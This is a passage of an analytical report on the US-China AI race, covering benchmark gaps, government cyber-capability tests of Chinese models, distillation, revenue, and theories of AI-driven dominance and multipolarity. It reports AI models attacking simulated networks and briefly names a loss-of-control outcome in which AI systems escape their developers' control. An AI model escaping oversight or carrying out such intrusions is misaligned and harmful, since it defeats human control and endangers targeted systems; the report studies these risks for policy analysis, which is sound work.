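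That run can also be surprisingly small. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI used an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, released a month later, which is almost 90 times as much compute for nearly the same ECI score. Grok 3 is an extreme case, and Chinese companies are not the only ones that train efficiently. OpenAI trained an open model that summer with about as much compute as R1 and got about the same score. The estimates also leave out failed experiments, which are hardest on developers with few chips.

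Followers need fewer experiments because they can copy methods that others have shown to work. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) point out in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Western observers closely study the technical papers Chinese developers publish. Open weights also let anyone build on a finished model. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recall the claim, in a leaked 2023 Google memo, that frontier developers had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival overtaking them. That claim looks half right, because rivals have repeatedly caught up, but no Chinese developer has yet taken the lead on the ECI.

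Another saving comes from a design called mixture of experts. *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, a Bloomberg explainer, describes how such a model activates only some of its specialised sub-networks for each request. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time.

Some of the closeness, however, comes from easy tests, on which very different models get similar scores. CAISI scores capability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker of two models solves half the tasks, a model 400 points ahead solves 91 percent. But if the weaker model already solves 95 percent, the same lead raises the stronger model's score only to 99.5 percent.

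CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. Z.ai claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on a difficult public test of hacking.

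### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

The two institutes used that hacking test again a few weeks later in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the company was due to publish its weights.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the first test, ExploitBench, from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to taking full control, which means being able to run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21 percent earlier that month, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.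 Kimi K3 achieved full control on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

In the second test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete attack shows only that a model can break into a small, weakly protected network.

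The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure the most those models could do. This is the right comparison for judging what a government could achieve with full access to its own country's models. Ordinary foreign customers, however, get the public versions of the American models, which have safeguards that can block hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, so it might be more useful to those customers for hacking even though it is the weaker model.

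Kimi K3's overall cyber score is much less certain than the other models' scores. The institutes ran only a selective set of tests because of the model's hosting setup, and they estimated the score from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. Still, the separate result on the simulated network also shows Kimi K3 trailing the frontier.

In the same month, Kimi K3 also became the first Chinese model to take first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A developer choosing a coding assistant could thus conclude from this model that China had caught up, while an intelligence agency choosing a tool for attacking networks could conclude that it had not.

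### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can save a developer much of the work of finding out how to solve hard problems. Developers often distil their own models into smaller ones, but American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from advanced American models. They called the practice "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports.

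The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's uneven results. This is plausible because a model trained on another's answers learns most about the tasks those answers cover, and American developers try to stop outsiders from obtaining answers about building attacks. But a company with few chips might also have trained less on long hacking tasks, which take a lot of computing power to practise. The test scores fit both explanations, so they do not show how much Chinese developers copied.

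A better test would be to see what happens when copying becomes harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers now hide more of their models' intermediate reasoning. The gap on Artificial Analysis's index looked wide the following month. But Washington had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips at about the same time, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, so the effect of the defences can't be isolated.

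### What could widen the gap again

Z.ai has reportedly delayed new models because it can no longer rent as many advanced chips abroad. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but these are slower than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. The shortage of advanced chips could matter more as developers turn from chatbots to agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves.

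In the simulated network attack, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten needs 22 independent attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A model that succeeds seven times out of ten needs only two. If all attempts use the same amount of compute, the weaker model needs 11 times as much to reach the same reliability. China would therefore need extra chips to compensate for weaker models, but it has fewer chips than the United States.

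Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was recently doubling roughly every month. If agents speed up building better models, a developer that can run more of them could pull ahead. The Decoder notes that Chinese companies also say their models accelerate their research. A lead in chips would therefore produce a growing lead in models only if the extra agents those chips could run contributed more than followers could gain by copying the results.

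Public rankings might not reveal such a lead, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it, and a government can restrict its release, as Washington did in June 2026. Leaving out Mythos Preview alone would nearly halve the apparent gap on ExploitBench, where CAISI's scores put GLM-5.2 36 points behind Mythos Preview and 19 behind the next-best American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It would hardly change the gap on PortBench.

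### Who earns money and whose models people use

The gap in revenue is far wider than the gap in test scores. Rhodium Group estimated in September 2026 that seven Chinese AI developers had combined annualised revenue of $10.7 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than $100 billion, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. ByteDance led the Chinese group with about $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August.

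These totals are rough. When customers buy models through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the revenue, whereas Anthropic counts the full price, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover selling access to models. Alibaba earned $1.8 billion from all AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*. Including all of those products would add about $5 billion a year to the Chinese total, which would still be less than a sixth of the American total.

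Usage looks very different on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese models handled 46.4 percent of its tokens and American models 35.7 percent, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). Anthropic handled only 14.8 percent of the tokens but received more than half the money. The Chinese share had risen from about 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, so it seems to have stopped growing over the summer. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices, and large customers often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its figures therefore show that Chinese models are popular in one price-sensitive market, but not that they lead the world.

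Low prices explain part of the contrast, and open weights explain much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's account, summarised by 张, other companies downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash and began selling access to it within hours of its release on 26 August 2026. By 15 September, 26 companies were doing so, eight of them at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days, while total use grew. Similarly, DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

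Chinese developers are trying to recover some of this money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year, and Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30 percent of related sales from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. It may struggle to enforce the licence because American copyright law generally requires a human author, and a model's weights come from an automated process. Amazon began offering GLM-5.3 in October under a revenue-sharing deal with Z.ai. An American company now earns money by distributing a Chinese model, which makes it hard to assign the resulting influence to either country.

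Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded Chinese model, which attracts foreign users but limits China's leverage over them. Giving models away also makes it harder for Chinese companies to finance the next generation. Rhodium Group puts Chinese investment in AI infrastructure at $139 billion in 2026, about 13 times the seven developers' annualised revenue. Investors have so far covered the difference, valuing DeepSeek at 163 times its revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. In Exame, Rhodium's Logan Wright warns that Chinese developers will depend on a favourable stock market, historically a risky bet in China.

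### What benchmarks leave out

The power a country gains from AI depends on how well its models do in tests, how many copies it can run, what they are connected to, and whether people trust them with important work. A country with the second-best model could gain more from AI than the leader if its companies and government used it more widely, provided that the extra benefit of having the best model stayed small.

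A common argument for China's prospects rests on its cheap open models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that these models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI. Their operations then generate real-world data that foreign developers cannot easily copy, even if their models score better on benchmarks. China already installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reports that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, is profitable, unlike many of its competitors.

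Installing many robots does not show that language models make them more productive, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements that need no such model. Stanford's researchers found that robots succeeded at only 12 percent of the real-world tasks in one test, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), so much of the advantage depends on machines that do not yet work well. Leaderboards cannot measure that advantage, so researchers would need to compare factories that adopted the models with similar factories that did not.

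## Arguments that AI could entrench one dominant state, or two

The United States leads China in AI models by several months. This is not dominance, but some writers argue that even so short a lead could become permanent once AI does the research that improves AI. They call the result a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014 for technological and other advantages that are enough for an actor "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also requires that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. This requirement matters because a state could be far ahead for a year and still lose its lead.

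### AI that improves AI

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, lay out the argument as its supporters make it:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then depends mainly on how good a developer's best AI is at research, so the leader improves faster than its rivals.
3. The gap grows until nobody can close it.
4. The leader's AI designs and mass-produces weapons that rivals cannot match.
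5. The leader disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the best-known case for expecting very rapid progress. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast. Developers use about 4.5 times more compute each year for their largest training runs. Each year, they also need only about a third of the compute needed a year earlier to reach the same performance, and improvements made after training add roughly another factor of three. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow roughly as fast as AI's. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade.

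That is a claim about the speed of progress, and it does not by itself show that one country would pull away. If China stayed six months behind while progress ran ten times as fast as today, its lag would equal five years of progress at the present pace, so the American advantage at any moment would be much larger. But China would still reach each level six months after the United States. The United States would become permanently dominant only if it used those six months to stop China, or if the lag grew.

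The argument therefore depends most on the claim that the leader's gains stay with the leader. The RAND economist Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts numbers on this. The technology gap feeds on itself at a yearly rate of

λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4,

where 1.4 is the current growth rate of AI software progress, *m* is how many times automation speeds it up, *s* is the share of software progress that matters for overall quality, and θ is the share of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy. With *m* at 4, *s* at one half and θ at one quarter, λ is about 0.5 and the gap widens. If rivals copy everything, θ is zero and automation adds nothing to the lasting gap. Sytsma chose one quarter for simplicity, and uses the result only as the top of a range that extends down to −0.3, where gaps shrink. Nobody has measured θ for automated AI research.

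According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that automation would make secrets easier to keep, because few or no humans would know them and it would be easier to stop AI systems from leaking them. That may be true of research ideas, but an automated researcher is itself a file, and a spy who stole it would gain the equivalent of the whole research staff. The spy would still need chips to run it, and chips are where China is weakest.

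David Thorstad disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that research would accelerate so sharply. Rendall and colleagues, who take the prospect of very rapid progress seriously, list his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest pieces on the other side. Thorstad mainly argues that good ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Research also has slow steps, such as building chip factories, that better software can't eliminate. These are good reasons to doubt that the acceleration would last long, but weaker reasons to doubt a short burst. A year or two might be enough to entrench the leader if it used that time to disarm its rivals.

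CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, and cites this as a reason not to assume that America's lead will last. If AI took over most of the research, China's advantage in researchers would lose much of its value, while America's advantage in chips would become more valuable.

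### Undermining nuclear deterrents

A state with far better AI would still face rivals with nuclear weapons, and it could not dominate the world without a way to counter them. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy but is fairly secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces.

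AI might make a disarming first strike possible by combining data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. The attacker would destroy them all at about the same time, and improved missile defences would shoot down any missiles the surviving forces launched, leaving the victim unable to retaliate. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a "strategic monopoly" of this kind would upend the nuclear balance. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues cite, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

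The attacker's difficulty is being confident, before attacking, that almost nothing will get through. If it has to destroy 100 weapons and has a 99 percent chance with each, its chance of destroying all of them is 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, it needs a success rate of about 99.95 percent per weapon. This calculation treats each attempt as independent. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might disable many weapons at once, but a single software fault could ruin the whole attack.

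Fearon argues that no AI could reliably estimate the odds, because the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it. The defender can also cheaply make the task harder by adding decoys, moving launchers at random and disconnecting command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. It could keep missile submarines in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy navies. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could still smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Most of these measures do not require advanced AI.

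This is a persuasive case against a confident first strike, but it does not remove the danger. Fearon grants that rebuilding a deterrent takes time and that the extra weapons bring their own risks. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A government that expected to lose its deterrent next year might attack before then.

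Fearon's argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Brazil have none, so a leader in AI could coerce them without solving the problem of submarines. Their security would depend on allies and conventional defences. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire.

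### Growth where the compute is

A country might also come to dominate peacefully by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought starts from the fact that economies today grow roughly exponentially, so that two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could replace human workers, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

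Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

in which Y₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Take two blocs with 60 and 40 percent of world output, growing at first by 6 and 4 percent a year. After ten years the larger one has 69 percent of the total, after fifteen years 86 percent, and after sixteen and a half years 98 percent.

The result requires each bloc's growth to depend on its own output. If the blocs trade and copy from each other, they grow more like one economy. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, could not outgrow the rest by cutting itself off, because the others could trade among themselves and grow faster. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output.

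Forethought finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. AI systems made in California might direct workers in Germany building new kinds of robots, which would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

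Other writers doubt that inventing the best AI is what makes a country rich. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the winners of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, even when others had made the key inventions. His argument fits the hopes of middle powers, which, Segal reports, expect adopting AI widely to matter at least as much as inventing it. But the United States could also lead in adoption.

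The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow, because firms and institutions have to reorganise their work around a new tool and test it where mistakes have serious consequences. Slow adoption would give trailing countries time to catch up economically. This is a weaker objection to the argument that automated AI research could entrench a lead, since an AI company can use its own models as soon as it finishes them.

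Sytsma shows that slow adoption and entrenchment can nevertheless go together. In his model, better technology leads to wider use, wide use generates data and experience that improve the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. Leaving out hardware and capital, the loop reduces to a technology gap T and a gap D in how widely each economy uses AI:

dT/dt = −aT + βD

dD/dt = −cD + ρT

Here *a* and *c* are the rates at which the follower closes each gap, β is how much use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases use. The lead compounds when βρ is greater than *ac*. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, the follower closes each gap at 20 percent a year and both feedbacks are 0.9. βρ is then 0.81 and *ac* is 0.04, so the lead grows without any intelligence explosion. In another, the follower closes the gaps at 25 percent a year and the feedbacks are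 0.05 and 0.1, so the lead disappears.

Slow adoption means a low ρ, and a low enough ρ would prevent dominance. No data exist on either feedback, and Sytsma draws both at random between 0 and 1. In the simplified version above, with gaps closing at 20 percent a year, about 83 percent of such draws make the lead compound. A high rate of dominance in simulations like these would therefore largely reflect the range the modeller chose. Sytsma presents his results as patterns, not forecasts. He also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that people can control it.

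### Dependence on chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019 for the power states gain from networks that everyone uses. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. SWIFT, the messaging system for international banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

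AI has similar hubs in chip design, advanced manufacturing and the companies that host frontier models. American developers mostly rent out access to their models, so profits and geopolitical leverage concentrate with them, as CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* observes. A foreign ministry or bank that builds its work around such a model takes the risk that Washington could cut off the service, as it briefly did in June 2026. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) models these feedbacks and predicts that countries without their own AI will accept foreign supply-chain risk as the systems become more important to national power. Its model is qualitative, so it cannot show how large that disadvantage would be.

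Dependence lasts only if the target cannot find a substitute. Open models that stay close to the frontier, cheaper inference, and more suppliers of good chips would weaken the leaders' leverage, as Leicht explains in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*. Using the leverage also gives its targets a reason to look for alternatives.

How soon a country can replace the chips or equipment it is denied depends on its size. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) estimates that a superpower cut off by the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could probably build its own supply chain in "a handful of years". Few other countries could do the same. Supply chokepoints therefore seem more likely to entrench two leaders over everyone else than one leader over the other.

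### Two technology stacks

A technology stack is the set of chips, software, cloud services and models that a country uses together. The United States and China could each offer partners a stack on condition that they avoid the other's. Leicht expects that if both restricted access to their best systems, middle powers would have to pick a patron and show that they could protect its secrets. A country that picked one would build data centres around its chips and train engineers to use them, so switching would become more expensive each year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* urges other states to act before they become more dependent and this bipolar structure becomes entrenched.

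Such an order would last only if the two stacks became hard to mix, and so far they mix fairly easily. Chinese open models run on American chips, and Amazon sells access to a Chinese model. Chips are harder to swap than models because developers have to adapt their software to each kind, so any lasting split would probably begin with hardware. If Chatham House is right that the market will fragment, there will be more than two stacks anyway.

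Stable dominance by two states is also hard to reconcile with runaway AI research. If a small lead grew without limit, one of the two states would eventually defeat or absorb the other. A lasting bipolar order requires the second-placed state to keep catching up with the first while all other states fall behind both.

### *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* and the Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by the same group as *The three main doctrines*, works out what states would do if the argument about automated research were correct. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, that AI comes to automate the main bottlenecks of AI research, and that the resulting systems can provide overwhelming military power. The quality of a state's best AI at research then determines every other strategic capability, and the leader's advantage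 can only grow. Superpowers respond by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The race ends in one of three ways:

- **Dominance.** One superpower gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else and keeps it.
- **War between major powers.** A trailing state realises that time is against it and attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can.
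- **Loss of control.** The AI systems escape their developers' control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future.

War is more likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader's work is easy to observe, because the trailing state can then foresee defeat. Secrecy might prevent an attack by hiding how far ahead the leader is, although a trailing state with no information might also fear the worst.

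In this account, middle powers cannot stop the race, and those with a chokepoint can only delay it. Those with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if AI development went too far, but it would be hard to define "too far", and there would be no smaller punishment to try first. The remaining option is to join one superpower and hope that it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

An ally that bets on its patron ends up free and safe only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war, and then chooses to respect the ally's sovereignty. The paper gives no probabilities for these conditions, but even if their chances were a generous 60, 70, 70 and 80 percent, each given that the earlier ones had been met, the ally would end up free and safe less than a quarter of the time. It would also have no recourse if the patron broke its promises.

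Forethought is slightly more hopeful in a newsletter on middle powers. It expects superintelligence to make the United States economically dominant by default, but points out that the United States needs its allies to beat China, which gives them bargaining power. They would have that power only until the race is decided, so they would have to obtain guarantees that still held once the United States no longer needed its allies.

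The three outcomes follow fairly directly from the assumption that a single factor decides everything. If espionage or copying keeps two states close together, both might reach very advanced AI without either dominating, which is not one of the three outcomes. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the leader in AI research still can't disarm its rival. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that its forecast would not hold if progress levels off before AI can automate research. In that case, it warns of mass manipulation, new weapons that upset deterrence, and middle powers losing diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automate their economies.

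### How to tell entrenchment from a passing lead

Analysts disagree about whether rivals can quickly imitate each breakthrough or will find it ever slower and costlier to catch up, as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Several observations would help to settle this:

| What to observe | Suggests entrenchment | Suggests a passing lead |
|---|---|---|
| Followers' lag in months | Grows over many releases | Holds steady or shrinks |
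| Cost of matching a breakthrough | Rises with each generation | Falls soon after the first success |
| Nuclear forces | Detection improves faster than states can hide weapons | States restore their deterrents in time |
| Income from AI | Stays with the companies that own the models and chips | Spreads to the firms and countries that use them |
| Countries cut off from chips or models | Still have no substitute years later | Switch within a few years |
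| National technology stacks | Countries have to choose one | Countries combine parts of both |

Current evidence on whether advantages in AI compound is mixed. The American share of new AI compute has risen since 2024, as expected if they do. But the lag of Chinese models behind American ones shows no clear trend, which suggests that copying and efficient training still offset the difference in chips.

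A steady lag would be less reassuring if progress sped up, because the same number of months would mean a larger gap in capability. Public rankings can miss models that developers keep for internal use, so outsiders would also need to know how much of the research AI does and how much it speeds up the development of new models. Sytsma recommends tracking how quickly countries put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware, and how much their models improve with wider use. In his simulations, a trailing country gains far more by responding while the economic gap is small than by waiting until it has widened, but a small gap is also the hardest to tell from an ordinary head start.

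## Would several AI powers be safer than one?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how many great powers make for a peaceful world, and writers on AI reuse much of their reasoning. The political scientists were thinking of armies and nuclear weapons, and mostly wanted to prevent war between great powers. Writers on AI also fear that one state will dominate the rest or that people will lose control of AI, and an arrangement that lowers one of these risks can raise another.

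### Two powers, many powers or a hegemon

Kenneth Waltz was the leading theorist of neorealism, which traces war to the lack of any authority above states. Each state has to protect itself, and its preparations frighten the others. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) argues that two great powers manage this danger better than several. Each of the two knows who threatens it and responds promptly to anything that might upset the balance. With several powers, no one is sure who should respond, and an ambitious leader can hope, as Hitler did, that the others will not unite.

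Two dominant powers also depend less on their allies than several powers do. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because losing its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956 the United States could refuse to support Britain and France over Suez without endangering itself. Waltz grants that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he thinks miscalculation among several powers is worse. Overreaction leads at worst to unnecessary arms spending and perhaps some limited wars, whereas miscalculation can lead to a world war.

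Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, reached the opposite conclusion. Among *n* powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. They argue that with more relationships, a state's opponent on one issue is more likely to be its partner on another. Each of five powers can also give a particular rival only a quarter of its attention on average, and if a quarrel needs some minimum of attention to become a war, fewer quarrels will become wars. An arms build-up is less alarming too, because a rival with four opponents cannot aim all its weapons at one of them.

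A third school thinks international order needs a dominant state, or hegemon. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, go on lending abroad in bad times and supply cash in a panic. Every country benefited, so smaller ones preferred to leave the burden to someone else. The political scientist Robert Gilpin made a similar argument about international politics in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A dominant state sets the rules and enforces them until a faster-growing challenger catches up, and a great war has often decided which state sets the rules next.

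Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Deutsch and Singer count a system as stable only if no state becomes dominant, so even a peaceful hegemony would not qualify.

### Which steps survive when the power is AI

The United States and China know that they are each other's main rival in AI, as Waltz would expect, but neither knows how strong the other is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Each government could conclude that it was ahead and go to war expecting to win. A bipolar AI world would therefore still have plenty of the miscalculation that Waltz blamed on having many powers.

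His ranking of the two evils looks even more doubtful in an AI race, where overreacting would mean building and deploying systems before anyone knew how to control them. If loss of control is a serious possibility, the harm could be far greater than that of some wasted weapons and a limited war.

Waltz credited both bipolarity and nuclear weapons for the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought. He called nuclear weapons "absolute" and conventional weapons "relative". The value of a tank army depends on the enemy's tanks, but once a state has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, building more adds nothing to its security. If a lead in AI can become dominance, AI is a relative weapon, and a government can never be sure that it has enough.

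If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive advanced AI, they should discourage war among nuclear states no matter how many AI powers there are. The number of AI powers would then matter more for countries without nuclear weapons, and for dangers other than a great-power war.

Two smaller parts of Waltz's case don't fit America and China well. He thought the Cold War superpowers had fewer disputes because they hardly traded with each other, but America and China each control supplies that the other needs. He also thought superpowers could do without their allies, as America could do without Britain in 1956, but America cannot easily replace TSMC or ASML.

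Deutsch and Singer's point about overlapping relationships applies best to AI, because countries that run Chinese models on American chips have a reason to discourage a complete break between China and the United States. Their point about attention applies poorly, because an AI accident can happen without any hostile attention, and thinly spread attention makes it harder to notice a rival's dangerous experiment. A state must divide its troops among its borders, but it can use copies of one hacking system against all its rivals at once.

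Kindleberger's reasoning also applies to safety research, warnings about dangerous capabilities and help in an emergency. All countries would benefit from these, and most would be tempted to leave the work to the leader. But the country best able to lead may choose not to, as Kindleberger's history of the 1930s shows. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended.

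If a lead in AI helped a country extend that lead, no challenger could catch up, and Gilpin's cycle of rising and falling hegemons would stop. That might prevent the war that usually ends a hegemony, but other countries would lose their main hope of replacing a bad hegemon.

### The case for a single leader or a leading coalition

Nick Bostrom described the idea of a single leader in its most general form in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system.

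A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems. Several states may see that an arms race is dangerous and still continue it, because none can trust the others to stop. An agency above them could forbid the race and enforce the ban. It could also stop one reckless laboratory from releasing something that harms everyone. Bostrom does not claim that a singleton would be good, and a bad one would be extremely hard to remove.

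In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies race ahead in AI. They could then use part of their lead for safety work during the most dangerous period. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its internal affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

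Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would let the United States approach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington would regard safety as an important goal. The offer would also require China to rely on a promise that the United States could break at any time, much like the middle powers that rely on a patron. Beijing might prefer to act before it was in that position.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a coalition instead of a single winner in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his "entente strategy", democracies secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and slow their adversaries' access to chips and AI. They use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to a growing group of countries in exchange for support. Eventually, the remaining rivals find it better to join than to stay outside. Amodei hoped this might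 lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

One advantage of a coalition over a single state is that its members can restrain each other. But the United States has most of the world's AI compute, so the other members would have little leverage over it except their control of supply-chain chokepoints. With compute distributed as it is today, an entente would be closer to American hegemony with allies than to a group of equals.

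In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. This is compatible with the earlier strategy if a coalition first gets ahead and then negotiates. The two are still in tension, because China has less reason to help slow frontier AI development if it expects its partners to use the time to isolate it.

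### The case for several powers

If several states can supply strong AI, a country that loses access to one supplier can turn to another, which gives it some bargaining power even if it builds no AI itself. The benefit would disappear if the suppliers acted together, or if the frontier premium became very large.

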